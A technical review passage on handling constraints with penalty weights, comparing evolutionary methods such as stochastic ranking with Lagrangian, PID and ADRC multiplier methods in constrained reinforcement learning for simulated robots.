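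A rising schedule is meant to follow this movement, but whoever sets it has to guess the interval in advance. Mezura-Montes and Coello Coello conclude that such a schedule may be as hard to transfer between problems as a fixed weight. The two limits also explain why Runarsson and Yao warn against a low starting weight when the constrained and unconstrained optima are far apart. While the weight is below the lower limit, selection depends only on the objective, so the early generations move the population in the wrong direction. Once the weight passes the upper limit, selection depends only on violation, so it favors whatever feasible region the population can reach most easily, even if a better one exists. The failure of Joines and Houck's rising weight on Michalewicz's test case 2 fits this account, because the two optima there are far apart.

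Starting with a high penalty has the opposite drawback, since over-penalization eliminates infeasible candidates that could link separate feasible regions. Runarsson and Yao class traditional evolution strategies as over-penalizing because these strategies start from feasible candidates and reject every infeasible one.

### Stochastic ranking

One could calculate the critical coefficients in each generation and choose r so that the penalty decides a fixed share of the comparisons. Runarsson and Yao set the share directly instead. Their method, stochastic ranking, sorts the population as follows:

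1. Start with the candidates in random order and go through the list from one end to the other, comparing each candidate with its neighbor.
2. If both are feasible, compare their objective values.
3. Otherwise, compare objective values with probability P_f and violations with probability 1 − P_f.
4. Swap the two if they are in the wrong order. Repeat the sweep as many times as there are candidates, or stop earlier if a whole sweep makes no swap.

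With P_f = 0.45, the infeasible candidate with a cost of 4 beats the feasible one with a cost of 10 in 45% of their comparisons. Some infeasible candidates therefore reach the top of the ranking and become parents, but feasible ones have a slight advantage. More sweeps strengthen that advantage by repeating the comparisons. With unlimited sweeps, any P_f below one half would lead to over-penalization, so the authors fixed the number of sweeps and varied only P_f.

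They tested the method on 13 benchmark problems with 30 runs each, using an evolution strategy that ran for up to 1,750 generations. At P_f = 0.45, all 30 runs found the optimum on six of the problems. To check that the good results did not come from the evolution strategy, they ran it again with Joines and Houck's rising weight in place of stochastic ranking. Stochastic ranking beat a linearly rising weight on best, median, mean and worst result on ten of the 13 problems. A quadratically rising weight did better than the linear one on most problems but beat stochastic ranking on only one. This comparison is more informative than the one on the welded beam because only the constraint handling changed.

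They also ran the method with P_f = 0, which ranks candidates much as Deb's rules do. The results were worse on six problems and roughly the same on the other seven, so over-penalization did no noticeable harm on about half of the benchmarks. Four of the six have equality constraints, and the feasible region of a fifth consists of many separate spheres, so one would expect infeasible candidates to help the search reach better feasible ones on these problems.

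Users must still choose P_f. Raising it from 0.45 to 0.475 improved the results on most problems, but only 6 of 30 runs found a feasible solution on test case 2, also one of the 13 benchmarks. On another problem, 20 of 30 runs found the optimum at 0.45 and all 30 did at 0.425. The best value therefore varies between problems, and a change of 0.025 can determine whether a run ends with a feasible solution. P_f has the advantage over a penalty weight of having no units. The same value, 0.45, gave good results on problems with very different scales, whereas the penalty weights in the previous section ranged from below 1 to several million.

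Here too, the rest of the algorithm affected the results. On test case 2, Runarsson and Yao did significantly better by reducing the rate at which the evolution strategy adapted its mutation sizes, without changing the ranking.

Both methods need several candidates to compare. Deb writes that his approach works only because a genetic algorithm has a population and compares its members in pairs, and that it is "not suitable for classical point-by-point search methods". This is slightly too strong, since a program that keeps one design and tries random changes to it could use the three rules to compare the old and new versions. But once it reached a feasible design, it would never accept an infeasible one, so it could cross a gap between feasible regions only in a single jump. A method that follows a gradient cannot use the rules directly, because they only rank designs and the method needs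 a score with a slope. Researchers who later applied stochastic ranking to neural-network policies kept a population of policies, but most constrained reinforcement learning trains only one and so still needs a number to multiply the cost.

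## Fixed penalties for simulated robots

Reward functions for simulated robots often contain penalties before anyone adds a formal constraint. Tessler and colleagues give the example of a humanoid that has to walk forward without falling. Its reward rises with forward speed and includes a bonus for staying alive and penalties for energy use and for the force of its feet hitting the floor. Each term has its own coefficient. A researcher can impose another limit by subtracting one more cost from the reward, with a fixed weight, and training the policy as before.

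### The ant and the circle

In 2017 Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot known as the ant. In their Circle task, the reward at each step is

R = (v_y·x − v_x·y)/(1 + |ρ − 10|)

where (x, y) is the ant's position, (v_x, v_y) its velocity and ρ its distance from the center. The reward is highest for running counterclockwise around a circle of radius 10, where it equals ten times the ant's speed. The cost is 1 for every step on which x is above 3 or below −3, so the safe region is a strip that contains only the top and bottom of the circle. There are no walls. The budget is 10 and a run lasts 500 steps. An ant that followed the whole circle at a constant speed would be outside the strip about 81% of the time, at a discounted cost of roughly 150.

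The fixed-penalty runs used weights of 1, 5 and 50. The penalty applied to an enlarged cost, C⁺, which is the real cost plus the probability that the ant will enter the unsafe region within the next 20 steps. A second neural network predicted this probability, so the penalty could start before the ant entered the region. Policies trained with a weight of 1 maximized reward but accumulated very high costs, while those trained with a weight of 5 minimized cost and never learned to earn any reward. The paper's discussion compares only these two weights.

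The reward formula suggests that the right weight is hard to guess because it depends on the ant's speed. On the unsafe part of the circle, the ant receives a reward of ten times its speed and loses at most twice the weight, since C⁺ is at most 2. Running there therefore gives a net positive reward at any speed above 0.2 with a weight of 1, above 1 with a weight of 5 and above 10 with a weight of 50. A small weight is enough to keep an ant that has barely learned to walk inside the strip, but a fast ant needs a much larger one. The required weight thus rises during training, much as the critical penalty coefficient does when an evolutionary population approaches the boundary of the feasible region.

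### A cost limit in place of a weight

In Achiam and colleagues' own method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), the user sets the budget and the software calculates the penalty weight. At each update, the software collects runs with the current policy and estimates which parameter change raises reward fastest, which raises cost fastest, and how far the current cost is from the budget. It then looks for the step with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget and the KL divergence between the new and previous policies at or below 0.01. Solving this problem also gives a new penalty weight at every update. If no nearby policy is predicted to meet the budget, the software takes a step that only reduces cost.

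CPO brought the cost close to the limit in all the paper's experiments, including Ant-Circle. A limit is also easier to choose than a penalty weight because it has a meaning outside the algorithm. Here, it is roughly the number of unsafe steps the user will tolerate.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than the results. It allows the cost after an update to exceed the budget by

√(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

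where δ is the limit on the KL divergence, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from letting the new policy choose one action. With the authors' values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995, this is about 5,600 times ε. Even an ε of 0.01 would permit a cost 56 above the budget of 10.

The researchers still tuned some settings. They tried three values for the one that controls how the software estimates an action's effect on later costs, and the highest value led to unsafe steps with the larger robots. In another task with the ant, they multiplied the predicted probability in C⁺ by 0.01 instead of 1.

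### A choice between two actions

A much smaller problem can produce a similar jump between two weights. Suppose that a policy makes a single choice. Action A has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action B has neither, and the budget is an expected cost of 0.4. If the policy chooses A with probability p, its expected reward and its expected cost are both p, so the best feasible policy chooses A 40% of the time. With a fixed weight λ, however, training maximizes

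p − λ·p = p·(1 − λ)

The best policy always chooses A when λ is below 1 and always chooses B when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score the same, so no value of λ makes the 40% policy the only best one.

The same thing happens whenever reward and cost rise in proportion between two policies, because no mixture of the two then scores higher than the better one. Tessler and colleagues write that the solution to the Lagrangian problem approaches the solution to the constrained problem as λ increases. In this example, increasing λ produces a feasible policy, but that policy earns no reward.

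This is only a possible explanation of the Ant-Circle result, which Achiam and colleagues did not test, and it fits the lower weight better than the higher one. The ant can earn reward without penalty by following the circle at the top and bottom of the strip and running straight along the edges in between, which Achiam and colleagues identify as the best constrained path. Earning nothing is therefore unlikely to be the best policy at a weight of 5, and training probably got stuck. An ant that cannot yet steer loses between 5 and 10 points for each step outside the strip, while one that stands still loses little or nothing, so training could make movement less probable before the ant has learned to run. Deb's binary genetic algorithm had a comparable problem with large weights, when the population converged on the first feasible beam it found.

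### Exact penalties

The two-action penalty applies to all of the cost, including the part that the budget allows. If it applies only to the excess, the objective becomes

p − r·max(0, p − 0.4)

For any r above 1, the best policy chooses A exactly 40% of the time, so this is an exact penalty, like the plain shortfall in the metal-part example. Squaring the excess leaves the policy over budget by 1/(2r), just as the metal part stayed too thin.

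These are instances of a general result, which *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) summarizes for reinforcement learning. A smooth penalty, such as a squared one, typically matches the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity. Some non-smooth penalties match it at a finite weight, under additional conditions on the problem.

An exact penalty is harder to use in practice because its weight must exceed a threshold that is usually unknown before training. In the example, this threshold is the optimal value of the Lagrange multiplier, which is how much the optimal reward would rise if one more unit of cost were allowed.

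The software also has to compare the budget with the policy's average cost, not with the cost of each run. In the example, a single run costs 0 or 1, so the excess over 0.4 is either 0 or 0.6. If the software penalizes each run's excess separately, the objective is p·(1 − 0.6r), and the jump returns at a weight of about 1.67.

Finally, the average cost is only an estimate. With batches of 100 runs, the estimate for a policy at p = 0.4 is typically off by about 0.05, so the penalty switches on in some batches and off in others. With a weight of 1.1, the penalty is barely large enough and has to be active in about nine batches out of ten to balance the reward, so p settles near 0.47. With a weight of 10, it has to be active in only one batch out of ten, and p settles near 0.34. The result therefore depends on the weight again, although the penalty is exact in theory. Belouadah and colleagues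 similarly warn that large penalty weights can increase the variance of the gradient and make policies too conservative.

Another option is to keep the squared penalty and move the limit. If the penalty used a limit of 1.01, a weight of 50 would give the metal part exactly its legal thickness of 1. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty*, Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020) apply this idea to a simulated bioreactor. They simulate many runs and adjust the safety margins until they can be confident that a required share of runs satisfies every constraint throughout. They consider a limit on the average inadequate for most engineering problems. The method needs a model of the process, and they still advise choosing the penalty weight carefully.

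### The same weight on different robots

Ant-Circle is a single task with a few weights. Tessler and colleagues tested four fixed weights on six robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. To prolong the motors' life, they wanted to keep average torque, the turning force at the joints, below 25% on their scale. The table gives the final reward, with the average torque in parentheses.

| Robot | Weight 0 | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 |
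|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94 (30.4%) | 65 (37.4%) | 17 (32.8%) | 12 (2.4%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364 (24.6%) | 3,199 (28.4%) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%) | 1,768 (31.4%) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%) | 617 (28.1%) | 1,152 (28.5%) | 119 (30.5%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,990 (37.8%) | 2,462 (40.8%) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%) | 1,234 (35.9%) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) |

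No single weight kept all six robots within the limit. At a weight of 0.1, HalfCheetah used little torque but got no reward, while the swimmer lost most of its reward and still exceeded the limit. The penalty may have stopped both HalfCheetah and the ant from moving. The ant kept 77% of its unpenalized reward, but the standard ant task gives a bonus of 1 for each of up to 1,000 steps, so an ant that stood still would score about 1,000.

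The choice of weight alone can't explain some of the failures. If training found the best policy for each weight, raising the weight would never increase the torque being penalized. But the swimmer's torque rose from 30.4% to 37.4% with the smallest penalty, and the humanoid's torque was higher at a weight of 100 than with no penalty. The penalty used discounted torque and the table gives plain averages, so small increases may mean little, but the swimmer's seven-point rise probably reflects noise or incomplete training.

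The experiment also tested no weights between 0.00001 and 0.1, a 10,000-fold range. Somewhere in that range, HalfCheetah went from ignoring the torque limit to earning no reward. A better compromise was possible, because the paper's adaptive multiplier reached a reward of 1,547 at 26.7% torque, slightly over the limit. More searching might have found a fixed weight that did as well. These runs therefore show that a weight may not transfer between robots, but they don't show how narrow the usable range is for each one.

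A finer sweep comes from Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. They applied the weight to policies that they had already trained, by making actions with a high predicted cost less likely:

new probability of action a ∝ old probability × exp(−λ·ĉ(a))

Here ĉ(a) is the predicted cost of the next step, divided by the standard deviation of the cost in that environment's training data. If two actions start out equally likely and ĉ is higher by 1 for one of them, that action's probability falls to 27% at λ = 1, 5% at λ = 3 and less than 0.01% at λ = 10. The change is gradual because the formula solves an optimization problem with a KL penalty for moving away from the old policy.

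The researchers tested eight penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in five environments: a grid world with hidden obstacles (DarkRoom), two navigation tasks with hidden hazards (PointGoal and CarGoal) and two running robots with a hidden speed limit. They recorded the largest weight up to which the return, the total reward of a run, stayed above 75% of its penalty-free value. They also looked for the weight with the fewest budget violations among those that did not clearly reduce the return.

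| Environment | Largest weight that kept 75% of the return | Fewest violations without a clear loss of return |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 1 | 0.3 |
| PointGoal | 30 | 1 |
| CarGoal | 10 | None |
| HalfCheetah | 10 | 0.3 |
| Ant | 30 | 10 |

The largest usable weights differ by a factor of 30. The tested values were about a factor of three apart, so the true ratio could be between 10 and 100. Dividing by the standard deviation should have removed simple differences in units, so much of the variation probably comes from the tasks themselves. Retraining cannot explain the variation either, because only the weight changed within each environment.

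A higher penalty weight λ did not always make the policies safer, and in the two navigation tasks the share of runs over budget sometimes rose with it. Kwon and colleagues prove that, given the same history, raising λ never increases the expected predicted cost of the next step. But the prediction covers only that step, and different actions lead the robot to different states.

Some tasks are less sensitive to the penalty weight. In a grid-world experiment in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023), weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked well, while 0.001 gave nearly the same result as no penalty. But *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2023), which combined evolution with reinforcement learning on simulated robots, also reports that no single weight suited every task.

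### Ending the run at a violation

In some tasks, a violation ends the run. In Tessler and colleagues' Mars Rover task, a rover crosses a grid with rocks and occasionally moves in a random direction. Shorter routes pass more rocks, and hitting one ends the run with a reward of −λ. A run can contain only one crash, so the constraint limits the probability of crashing, to 1% in one experiment and 50% in another. In a task from Achiam and colleagues, the ant collects apples worth 10 points each and has to avoid bombs. Bombs count toward a cost budget, but a fall ends the run and carries a fixed penalty of 10 points.

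Ending a run is a penalty because the robot loses the reward it would have earned later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that would have earned 1 point per step loses 99 points, and one that would have earned 10 per step loses 990. Unlike a fixed weight, this penalty scales with the reward and grows as the policy improves.

This works only if the remaining reward is positive. The rover receives a small negative reward for each step. Suppose this is −1 and a goal worth 10 points is 20 steps away. Without discounting, continuing to the goal is worth −10, so crashing on purpose scores better unless the crash penalty is above 10.

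Termination resembles the evolutionary method of rejecting infeasible candidates, but it discards only the rest of one run instead of the whole candidate. The policy can still learn from the steps before the violation, so training can begin with an infeasible policy. However, a milder form of the shortage of feasible candidates remains. If an untrained robot has a 10% chance of failing at each step, only about 0.5% of its runs last beyond 50 steps, so the training data contain little about the later parts of the task.

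Rejection also stops an evolutionary search from passing through infeasible solutions to reach a better one. Termination lets training pass through network parameters that produce unsafe behavior, but it stops the robot from crossing an unsafe area to reach a better place. It is therefore a poor match for a budget like the one in Ant-Circle, which allows some unsafe steps on average. Ending the run at the first unsafe step would be much stricter than that budget, and ending it once the cost reached 10 would limit every run instead of the average.

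## Lagrange multipliers that adjust the penalty during training

Fixed penalty weights fail partly because nobody knows the right value before training. The usual remedy in constrained reinforcement learning is to start with any weight and correct it as costs come in. After each round of training, the software estimates the policy's expected cost J_C and updates the Lagrange multiplier λ:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(J_C − d))

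where d is the budget and η (eta) is a step size. This is the dual-ascent update.

In the two-action example with a budget of 0.4, suppose each round of training finds the best policy for the current multiplier λ. That policy always takes A, the costly action, when λ is below 1 and always takes B when λ is above 1. With η = 0.4, a round of A raises λ by 0.24 and a round of B lowers it by 0.16.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
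|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 0 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 1.12 | 0.96 |
| Action | A | A | A | A | A | B | B | A | B | A |

From round 5 onward, the pattern A, B, B, A, B repeats, so A appears two times in five, exactly what the budget allows. The overall share of A is 70% after ten rounds, 43% after 100 and 40.3% after 1,000. This share must approach 40% because the total excess cost so far equals λ divided by η. Since λ never rises above 1.2, the total excess never exceeds 3, however many rounds there are.

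But the policy is never the 40% mixture in any single round. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 1 without changing this.

### An evolutionary rule from 1992

Bean and Hadj-Alouane had proposed similar feedback for genetic algorithms in 1992. Their rule checks the best candidate in each of the last k generations. If all were feasible, the program divides the penalty weight by a factor β₁. If all were infeasible, it multiplies the weight by β₂, and otherwise it leaves the weight alone. Both factors are above 1, and they differ so that the weight does not bounce between the same two values. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) credits Borkar (2005) with formalizing the multiplier update for reinforcement learning.

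The effect also appears in the metal part example with a plain shortfall penalty, where the best thickness jumps from 0 to the legal value of 1 as the penalty weight passes 1. If the weight starts at 0.4, with β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 2, and the population converges before each update, the weight goes through 0.4, 0.8, 1.6, 0.53, 1.07 and 0.36. The best part alternates between illegal and legal, much as the policy alternates between A and B.

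This alternation does little harm in the evolutionary case, because the part of thickness 1 is the correct answer and the program can save it when it appears. In the two-action example, neither A nor B is correct, so no single round produces an answer worth saving.

Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule also considers only whether the best candidates are feasible, so a violation of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 1,000, whereas dual ascent changes the multiplier in proportion to the violation. But multiplying by a fixed factor works at any scale, since 20 doublings take a weight from 1 to about a million, while a good η for dual ascent depends on the units of reward and cost. The evolutionary rule would therefore suit Michalewicz's test case 2, which needed a weight in the millions, better in this respect.

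They called their method a dual genetic algorithm, which suggests they drew on the same theory of duality. Their rule departs from that theory by using only the sign of the violation, and the user has to choose k, β₁ and β₂ by judgment.

### The duality gap

The theory starts from the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at a given multiplier:

D(λ) = max over π of [J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)]

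For a feasible policy, the part after the first minus sign is zero or negative, so the policy's Lagrangian value is at least as high as its reward. D(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward. The optimal multiplier λ* minimizes this bound. Any difference between the minimum bound and the best feasible reward is the duality gap.

In the two-action example, D(λ) is 1 − 0.6λ for λ below 1 and 0.4λ for λ above 1. Its minimum is 0.4, at λ = 1. The best feasible policy also has a reward of 0.4, so the gap is zero. The slopes of −0.6 and 0.4 are the excess costs of the two policies with their signs reversed, so dual ascent moves λ downhill on D. (The name comes from minimization problems, where D is a lower bound and the update climbs.) D is the maximum of a set of straight lines, so it is convex even if the policy is a large neural network, and λ cannot get stuck in a false minimum.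 The theory thus defines the right weight and gives a direction in which to look for it, while Bean and Hadj-Alouane's rule does neither for a general design problem.

Now suppose the policy must either always choose A or always choose B. Only B is feasible, with a reward of 0. D(λ) doesn't change, because the best policy at each multiplier was already one of these two. The lowest bound is still 0.4, so the gap is now 0.4.

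A single beam design is in the same position. The building code applies to every beam, so an engineer can't satisfy it by tossing a coin between a cheap beam that buckles and an expensive one that doesn't, even though the average of the two might meet the code.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that constrained reinforcement learning with randomized policies has no duality gap, even though the problem is not convex in the policy. The result requires that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy meets the constraints with some margin. Their proof describes a policy by the discounted share of time it spends on each action in each state. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are a weighted average of theirs, so its expected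 reward and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. For example, if one policy has an expected reward of 10 and an expected cost of 2, and another has a reward of 20 and a cost of 6, then some policy has a reward of 15 and a cost of 4.

Consequently, the curve of the best reward against the budget never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At any budget, some straight line touches the curve and lies nowhere below it, and the slope of that line is λ*. The policy that achieves the average produces the same average shares as tossing a coin at the start of each run and following one of the two policies throughout. It is not an average of the two networks' parameters.

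The result depends on the constraint being an expected value under known conditions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample for a stricter problem, in which the policy has to perform well under a range of possible transition probabilities. In that example, the duality gap disappears only when the upper and lower limits of the uncertain probability are equal.

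For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues show that the gap is at most

(B₀ + λ·B)·ε/(1 − γ)

with one constraint. B₀ and B are the largest possible reward and cost per step, λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly stricter budget, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the network's error in representing action probabilities. If B₀, B and λ are all 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the gap is at most 2, where the largest possible total reward is 100.

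That is a small loss, but the condition is harder to meet than it looks. Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. Such a network can't represent a policy that steers left around an obstacle in 40% of runs and right in 60%. The proof that dual ascent converges also assumes that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy at every multiplier, which nobody can guarantee for a large network.

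Their experiment shows the effect of both conditions. An agent must cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When an exact shortest-path algorithm found the best policy for each multiplier, the gap almost disappeared. With a single policy gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly. When the researchers merged neighboring grid cells so that the policy had to treat them alike, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grid the agent did not learn a successful route.

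### When the right multiplier gives the wrong policy

A zero gap means that the lowest bound equals the best feasible reward, but a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* can still be infeasible. In the two-action example, all policies score the same at λ = 1, including the one that always chooses A and exceeds the budget by 0.6.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a less artificial case. An agent moves between a base R0 and two regions, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. Tossing a coin at every step solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each place.

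No pair of multipliers makes this policy the only optimal one. Let a step at the base be worth 1, and let steps in the two regions be worth λ₁ and λ₂. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policies return to the base every second step, so they spend only half their time in the regions, which together need two thirds. If either multiplier is above 1, the agent does best by moving to the region with the larger multiplier and staying there. The optimal multipliers are λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, where every step is worth 1 and all policies tie, including one that never visits R2.

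The paper's remedy is to make the multipliers an input to the policy, alongside the ordinary state. Training covers many multiplier values, so the policy learns how to act at each. After deployment, the dual-ascent update continues to adjust the multipliers, and the policy changes its behavior in response. In the two-action example, the deployed system would keep repeating A, B, B, A, B.

Under assumptions similar to those of Paternain and colleagues, the long-run average then satisfies the constraints with probability one. The average reward is within η·B²/2 of the optimum, where B is now the largest excess or slack in one step. With η = 0.4 and B = 0.6, this bound is 0.072. Reducing η to 0.004 shrinks the bound to 0.00072, but λ rises by only 0.0024 per round. If λ started at zero, the system would choose A about 417 times in a row before first choosing B.

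This is reasonable for a monitoring robot that runs for months, but less so for one that does a single short job. It also means there is no finished policy to inspect, because the guarantee covers the policy and the update rule together.

Kwon and colleagues likewise adjust a multiplier after training, from one run to the next. The average multiplier peaked within the first three runs in their navigation and running tasks, and around the tenth run in the grid world. The peaks were 25% to 46% of the highest value allowed, and the multiplier then declined slowly.

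### Oscillation and PID control

Most training software doesn't find the best policy for each multiplier. It changes the network slightly, updates λ and repeats. In the two-action example, one can approximate this by letting the probability p of choosing A change at a rate of 1 − λ, while λ changes at a rate of α·(p − 0.4). Differentiating the first rate and substituting the second gives

p″ = −α·(p − 0.4)

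where p″ is the acceleration of p. This is the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring. Ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, p swings around 0.4 forever, and λ follows a quarter of a cycle behind. The multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back within budget, so the penalty is strongest at the moment when the policy no longer needs it.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle delay with a simulated four-legged robot. They explain it in terms of control engineering. The dual-ascent multiplier is a running total of past excess costs, which engineers call integral control, and poorly tuned integral controllers are known for overshooting. The standard improvement is a PID controller, which adds a proportional and a derivative term:

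λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

Δ is the current excess over the budget, I is the running total of the excess (never below zero), and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last measurement, or zero if the cost fell. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, this is ordinary dual ascent with K_I as its step size.

Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just risen from 31 to 35, and the running total is 30. With gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.05, the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, so λ is 1.5. If the cost then drops to 25, the proportional and derivative terms fall to zero and λ immediately drops to 0.3. Under integral control alone, λ would have been 0.3 both times.

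In the two-action example, a proportional term of strength β adds friction to the spring:

p″ = −α·(p − 0.4) − β·p′

where p′ is the speed at which p changes. The swings now die out, and p settles at 0.4 with λ = 1. Training can therefore end at the right mixture even though a fixed multiplier of 1 does not favor it over any other policy. This is a case of schedule dependence that helps.

The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot has to reach goals or buttons while avoiding randomly placed hazards. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with cost limits from 25 for the point robot to 200 for Doggo. With ordinary dual ascent, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most environments. On one Doggo task with K_I = 0.01, adding a proportional gain of 1 damped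 the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, which ranged from 50 to 200.

Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but the robot earned less reward because the multiplier jumped between extremes. With the proportional term, K_I could range from about 0.0001 to 0.1 on another Doggo task without causing large oscillations or losing much reward. In a further test, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

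The researchers summed the excess cost over all of training. The proportional term reduced this total in all four environments, as long as K_I was below 0.1. Each result averages only four runs, and the paper plots the overshoot without giving figures for its size, so the improvement is hard to compare with later work.

Multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies the right multiplier and all the right gains by ten. To avoid having to retune them, they rescale the cost gradient at each update to the length of the reward gradient, so that a multiplier of 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. Training then went almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

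### Fixed, integral and PID multipliers on eight tasks

A larger comparison casts doubt on the benefit of PID control. Spoor and colleagues trained policies on four navigation tasks and four running robots with a speed limit, in 2,480 runs in total. They tried 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on each task, with ten runs of 35 million steps at each value. They used the resulting curves to find the multiplier that should meet a given cost limit, and compared it with dual ascent and a PID rule.

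The best fixed multiplier still differed between tasks even with the gradient rescaling from Stooke and colleagues, so differences in units alone don't explain why a penalty weight fails to transfer.

The table gives the average return on the running robots at a cost limit of 25, with the average cost in parentheses.

| Robot | Best fixed multiplier | Dual ascent | PID rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
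| Walker2d | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

The fixed multipliers should have produced costs near 25 but produced costs between 0.5 and 6.3. Spoor and colleagues attribute such deviations to smoothing their curves. If smoothing caused errors this large, the cost must also change steeply with the multiplier, which is another example of weight sensitivity.

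Among the methods that kept the average cost within the limit, dual ascent got the highest reward on two robots and the PID rule did on the other two. Individual runs varied widely. The PID rule's cost on HalfCheetah averaged 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28, so some of its runs may well have exceeded the limit.

The PID rule in this study was also weak. It had gains of K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term, while Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. With a gain of 0.0001, an excess cost of 100 adds only 0.01 to the multiplier. The gains aren't exactly comparable, because Stooke and colleagues divided costs by ten, but the results are little evidence of what a strong proportional term would do. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one setting, which they describe as the most common in practice.

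*Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID-controlled and ordinary multipliers, even after considerable tuning. In its car task, the average cost during training was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the worst 1% of runs had costs above 83 with PID and above 64 without.

Adjustable multipliers can beat the best fixed one. Dual ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on two of the navigation tasks and did better on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the different course of training. On Michalewicz and colleagues' generated test problem, however, both rising schedules did worse than a well-chosen constant weight. Those schedules rose regardless of what the population did, whereas dual ascent responds to the policy's actual cost.

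Dual ascent also uses much less compute. The sweep of fixed multipliers took 250 runs per task, at about 23 processor-core hours each, while dual ascent needed ten runs for each cost limit. A practitioner who wants the trade-off at every possible limit would still need the sweep.

### Moving targets and stronger corrections

Two methods from 2026 try to correct violations sooner. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), another technique from control engineering, to change the PID rule in two ways. The method compares the cost with a moving target that starts at the policy's current cost and falls smoothly to the budget. It also estimates how much of the change in cost comes from sources other than the multiplier, such as noise and the policy's own learning, and compensates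 for that part.

The researchers measured the share of training that each method spent over budget. On a racing-car task with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, the share was 81% for dual ascent, 72% for PID and 47% for ADRC. With DDPG, the shares were 71%, 72% and 68%, so ADRC's advantage nearly disappeared.

The paper's summary reports a reduction in violations of up to 74%. This matches the best of three values that the researchers tried for one gain on the racing-car task, where the share over budget fell from 79% with PID to 20%. The other two values gave 33% and 70%, so the reduction could be as small as 12%, depending on a gain that the user has to choose. The speed of the moving target also mattered, with five settings giving shares between 33% and 63%. All of these results are better than PID's 79%, but they vary considerably with tuning.

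The moving target is itself a schedule that relaxes the budget early in training and tightens it later, much as Joines and Houck's rising weight allowed infeasible candidates at first. When Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target, the share over budget rose from 33% to 65%, so a good part of the method's success seems to come from the schedule.

CSPO, the method of Belouadah and colleagues, keeps dual ascent and adds an immediate correction while the policy is over budget. During a violation, the effective multiplier is

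λ + α·g/‖∇g‖²

where g is the excess cost, ‖∇g‖ is how steeply the cost changes with the network's parameters, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The formula comes from calculating the shortest step back to the budget. If the excess is 10 and the steepness is 5, a step of length 2 is enough, but with a steepness of 1 it has to be 10 long. A fixed squared penalty would push harder on the steep slope, where the policy is more likely to overshoot.

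The correction is the gradient of a squared penalty, which on its own leaves a small violation at any finite weight. The multiplier removes that violation. For the metal part, the combined function is x + λ·(1 − x) + r·(1 − x)² for x below 1. At λ = 1 the first two terms add up to 1 for every thickness, so thinning the part no longer reduces their sum, and any positive r is enough to rule out an illegal part. Similarly, Belouadah and colleagues prove that adding their correction does not change which points satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum of the constrained problem.

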